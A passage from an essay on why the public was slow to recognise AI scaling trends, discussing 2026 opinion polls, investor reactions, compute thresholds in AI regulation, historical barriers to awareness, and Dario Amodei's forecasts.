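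Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, distrusts single surveys, so he compared five. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, though many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's latest survey. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

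People who know AI products well do not like them more than other people do. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but Gottfried and colleagues found that those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. All these polls are American, and Faverio and Kikuchi note that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed are less concerned about AI than Americans are.

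### Do people expect AI to keep improving?

The question pollsters ask regularly that comes closest to the trend is whether AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow, and 16 per cent were not sure. When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a similar question of about 2,100 adults in late September, 64 per cent thought the pace was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

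The two sets of figures look alike, but Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly, which is higher than the later figure. The difference does not show that people became less worried over the summer, because the samples and the wording also differed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that in a September poll of 2,051 adults, most wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

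The answer "too fast" also combines what a person thinks is happening with whether they like it. A teacher who resents finding AI in every piece of school software could give that answer without believing that the models are improving.

Questions about danger are better indirect evidence. In the October poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Very few people who see a high risk of extinction can also believe that AI will stay roughly as capable as it is. So perhaps a third of Americans expect AI to become far more powerful, which is a stronger expectation than the scaling laws alone would justify.

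Few people who expect powerful AI can have got the idea from scaling curves. When Pew asked people what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots, and the next most common answer was robots and science fiction, at 8 per cent. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and account for much of the progress since 2024. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that people relate AI to the film *Terminator*. People who expect powerful machines because of a film hold a view close to the strong scaling hypothesis without having seen the evidence for it, and laboratory results are unlikely to change their confidence.

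Pollsters also have trouble keeping up with AI progress. On 21 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they thought AI would be able to solve mathematics problems that the best human mathematicians can't (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, 2026), although OpenAI's models had already begun to do so.

Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, described the gap more sharply. He said most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether progress was exponential or faster than that. This is one observer's impression, but it fits Pew's survey answers. Many people knew the products and disliked the pace, but there is little sign that they were following the measurements.

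### Investors and the trend

Investors could watch revenue, so they did not need to understand a model's loss to invest in scaling. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The company had raised $124 million in May 2021, when it had no product. Its stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, about 650 times as much. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) calls this the largest listing in history.

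The money has mostly gone into computing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion. Four of OpenAI's compute contracts total about $710 billion, payable over several years, according to Infobae's opinion piece *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). That is 14 times the company's current annualised revenue.

These sums show that investors expect large sales of AI, but not necessarily that they believe the scaling hypothesis. A company that expected no better models would still need chips to serve its existing customers. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which can continue only until they hold most of it. After that,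 Epoch AI points out, the whole industry would have to add compute faster for them to keep scaling at the same rate.

The stock market's behaviour in early December 2026 suggests that investors care more about revenue than loss. On 4 December Anthropic published a curve showing that its loss had fallen rapidly, two weeks after OpenAI had done the same. That day shares in AI companies dropped around the world because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months. According to Infobae, shares fell 12 per cent at CoreWeave and 9.4 per cent at Oracle, which both sell computing to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Raffel's comparison with supersonic airliners seems apt, because a laboratory can be certain that a larger model will have a lower loss and still find no one to pay for it.

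### Compute thresholds in law

Governments began acting on the idea that scale matters within a year of ChatGPT's release. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model was publicly known to have used that much, and the best outside estimate for GPT-4 was a fifth of it. A threshold above every known model makes sense only if larger models are coming and are likely to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so the order relied on the middle claim, that lower loss through scale brings broader ability.

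Other governments chose similar thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
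| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | It took effect in January 2026 |

Of the American rules since withdrawn, the executive order dealt with reporting, and the Diffusion Framework would have controlled exports of chips and of the most advanced models.

Under the EU AI Act, a model above the threshold counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can persuade regulators otherwise. The developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also give a smaller model this status. SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its threshold includes compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining.

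Compute is a practical legal test because developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to run safety tests on. Large training runs are also expensive, so rules based on compute don't affect small companies and universities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute this way but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. Some large models are harmless, some small ones are dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

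Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had raised a similar objection in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but lighter requirements.

A fixed compute threshold can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that if compute kept growing, between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. A rule written for a few exceptional models could then apply to hundreds, many of them well behind the best.

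Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations showed the opposite problem, since a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold can miss highly capable models, as McCandlish said according to IT之家. Anthropic described that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has proposed lowering it to 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

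Lowering the threshold would help for a limited time. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is that developers need about one-sixth as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same ability, though this is very uncertain and counts the switch to reasoning models as a better method. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about 15 months. At Patel and Han's slower rate for published pretraining methods, a little under twofold a year, the same drop would take more than three and a half years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time they would catch more models that pose no particular risk.

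Some proposals for international agreements depend more heavily on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried about plans that would let researchers publish better algorithms freely because inspectors would be watching every computer large enough to exploit them. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations or fewer are enough to train a leading model, inspectors would have to watch far more computers. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models but not all, and that the strongest ones may have used more.

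Compute thresholds are cruder than the scaling laws of 2020, because they compare models from different laboratories and years as though the models differed only in scale. Legislators adopted the idea of scale in 2023, just as differences in method were beginning to explain much of the difference in models' abilities.

### Seven barriers and when they fell

ChatGPT came out almost three years after the 2020 scaling laws. Each of the usual explanations for the delay in public recognition involves a barrier between the evidence and the public. If one of these barriers was the main cause, public attention should have risen soon after that barrier disappeared.

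| Barrier | When it mostly fell |
|---|---|
| News of the pandemic took up people's attention | 2021 to early 2022 |
| OpenAI had a waiting list for GPT-3 | November 2021 |
| Large models did not follow instructions reliably | January 2022 |
| No capable model had a free and simple chat page | November 2022 |
| Many researchers doubted that scale was enough | partly, during 2023 |
| Laboratories kept their recent loss figures private | November and December 2026 |
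| The main evidence was in the form of loss | it has not fallen |

Mass attention immediately followed only the fourth of these. The others may still have mattered, because several barriers may have had to fall before the last one made a visible difference. But the timing does rule out the simplest versions of some explanations.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern gave the pandemic as one reason for the delay. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, when most people were preoccupied with the pandemic. Gwern had deliberately stopped following it after January 2020 to study deep learning, and believed that nearly everyone else had done the opposite. A shortage of graphics chips also kept many people from experimenting with new models themselves.

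The pandemic may explain some of the silence in 2020, especially among technically minded people who would otherwise have looked at GPT-3. It can't explain much after that. In 2021 cryptocurrencies and digital art tokens attracted plenty of public attention. By the spring of 2022, when the pandemic took up much less of the news, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's instruction-tuned models still attracted little notice outside the field. The pandemic also can't explain the response to GPT-2, which had appeared a year before it and which journalists had mostly covered as a danger.

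If restricted access delayed public recognition, the few people who got in should have changed their minds before everyone else. Many did, including the university researchers who tried GPT-3 on their students' problems, but they had chosen to apply and so were probably already more open to persuasion. OpenAI dropped the waiting list a year before it released ChatGPT. After that, the effort of signing up for a programmers' service kept people out, and the comparison of OpenAI's three releases suggests that this effort mattered a great deal.

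The lack of instruction tuning also explains only part of the delay. Someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 could get a rambling answer to a simple question and conclude that it was a toy. But OpenAI made instruction-tuned models the default in January 2022, and the public took another ten months to notice. Tuning seems to have been necessary for mass recognition but not sufficient.

Expert doubt probably did not hold the public back directly, because the public moved before the experts did. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, only 17 per cent thought that scaling would solve practically any important problem, so a journalist who asked around would have heard a lot of doubt. But the public began using ChatGPT within days of its release, while the large change in machine learning researchers' forecasts shows up in a survey from the autumn of 2023. Journalists had also not been especially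 cautious about GPT-2 in 2019, when they overstated its dangers. Expert doubt probably slowed recognition less directly, because few respected researchers were urging journalists to write about the trend.

The lack of public scaling curves may have mattered more after ChatGPT. When news organisations reported in November 2024 that scaling had hit a wall, readers had no data to check this against. One of the people confirming it was Ilya Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, so the public could reasonably have believed him.

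Of the explanations for the delay, secrecy fits the timing worst. OpenAI was most open when the public was paying least attention. In 2020 anyone could read the scaling laws and the results for all eight GPT-3 models for free. Some important work was kept secret, such as Gopher, which DeepMind withheld for a year, but this mattered more to forecasters than to the public. The companies became far more secretive after ChatGPT. Kaplan writes that laboratories rarely share data on loss, and Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, explains that publishing its figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position.

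Secrecy could still explain why people knew little about the trend between 2023 and 2026, but openness might have misled them. If OpenAI had published its models' losses at the end of 2025, readers would have seen little improvement since GPT-4, apart from a modest gain with GPT-4.5. Many would have concluded that progress had stopped, although o1 and o3 had made large gains through reinforcement learning.

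Another reason for the delay was the form of the evidence. Someone who learned in 2020 that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent had no way to connect this with anything a computer might do for them. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 per cent. Anyone could see the improvement in that comparison without knowing what loss was, although a later analysis put GPT-4's rank considerably lower.

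OpenAI could not have made such a comparison about future models in 2020 because nobody could translate a future loss into an exam result. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, making much the same point as Pachocki, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The public therefore had trouble interpreting loss partly because researchers did too. But this difficulty could be overcome, since in 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves made news in several languages within days, by which time readers had some reason to care about the numbers.

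People still judge AI by the free tools they know, a barrier to recognition that Gwern described in 2022 and that ChatGPT did not remove. The AI that the most Americans now use is probably the summary at the top of search results, which 60 per cent of adults told Pew they read. Search engines have to produce these summaries cheaply and almost instantly, so the summaries are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

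Even people who pay for a good model may not notice it improving. Gottfried and colleagues found that searching for information was the most common use of chatbots. Chatbots already gave decent answers to questions about recipes or tax allowances in 2024, and much of the progress since then has been in mathematics, programming and long tasks, which most users never try.

### How confident should an outsider have been?

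The public arguably did nothing wrong. Even Amodei, who had access to OpenAI's unpublished results, remembers giving the scaling hypothesis about even odds in 2019, and outsiders with less information had reason to be less sure. Steinhardt's paid forecasters, who were trying to be accurate, greatly underestimated the results of 2022.

Careful people could have read the same papers and still disagreed widely about the scaling hypothesis, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that in January 2020 someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that scaling would bring broad ability. GPT-3 then stayed on the predicted curve and learned some arithmetic. If this result was three times as likely with the hypothesis true as with it false, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If the Chinchilla and PaLM results in the spring of 2022 were equally strong evidence, the odds become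 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. Someone who started at 1 per cent would have reached only about 8 per cent by then. The factor of three is a guess, but any modest factor would have left the two people far apart.

Two published findings also made the sceptics' case look stronger than it was. The growth in compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 was too fast for anyone to keep paying for, and the 2020 advice on model size led people to underestimate what a laboratory could get for its money. People who concluded from them that scaling would run out in the mid-2020s had reasoned well from the best information available.

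Outsiders also had good reason to distrust confident forecasts from technology companies. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years, but they did not. An ordinary person in 2020 could not easily have known that the scaling researchers' forecasts would prove more accurate than those of the driverless-car enthusiasts. The researchers look perceptive now partly because people have stopped talking about the technologists whose forecasts were wrong.

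This defence works better for the strong hypothesis than for the narrow claim. By the end of 2020, anyone who had looked into it should have been fairly confident that loss would keep falling for some time, but most people had never heard of the scaling curve. It is fairer to criticise the public's lack of attention. Governments plan for floods that are much less likely than 25 per cent, so even a 25 per cent chance that computers would soon write, program and reason to a useful standard was worth some public discussion, and there was almost none outside a small circle.

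### Amodei's surprise

Limited access and a lack of instruction tuning do not seem to fully explain the delay. By early 2026 large, instruction-tuned models had been free to use for more than three years, yet in February Amodei told Patel that his biggest surprise since their last interview, three years before, was how few people recognised that "the end of the exponential" was near. He found it "absolutely wild" that people were still discussing the same old political issues.

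His claim was much stronger than the scaling laws. He used "the end of the exponential" to mean the point at which AI matches highly expert people across most intellectual work. He expected AI to handle whole programming projects within one or two years, and thought that in a sane world it would be "outside the mainstream" to doubt that AI would reach this point by 2035. His remaining doubts were about disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories, and about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

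A person could accept every loss curve from 2020 to 2026 and still disagree with Amodei. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and it is uncertain how far skills from mathematics and programming will carry over to other work. Amodei says he already sees substantial carry-over, but outsiders can't verify that as easily as they could have verified a scaling law in 2020. The public may not share his view simply because it is unconvinced.

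The public also appears less oblivious in polls than he suggests. In the same month as the interview, nearly two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, though it was not yet a leading political issue. By October it was closer to being one. Data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, and about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

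Amodei also has an interest in the claim. Anthropic's value depends on investors and customers believing that its next models will be far better, and it went public nine months after the interview. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the company's warnings have served it well. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced a delay to its next model, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Infobae points out that, by the AI companies' own account, they lose business if they slow down alone but not if they all slow down together.

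These arguments are a reason to look for better evidence than Amodei's word, but they don't show that he is wrong or insincere. He held much the same view at OpenAI in 2017 or 2018, before there was a product to sell. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company also disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The polls are more reliable than his impression of what the public recognises, since he meets few typical members of the public.

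Amodei argues that AI has not yet changed more of daily life because its spread through the economy, though fast, lags behind the rapid improvement in the models. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which individual developers who follow AI news adopted many months before large companies did. Large companies have to get legal approval, arrange security permissions and train their staff. If he is right, public recognition should rise as AI reaches more people's work.

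Pew's figures do not fit that very well so far. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 per cent between early 2025 and February 2026. But the share who had heard a lot about AI rose only from 47 to 48 per cent between June 2025 and February 2026, and concern was about as common as in 2023.
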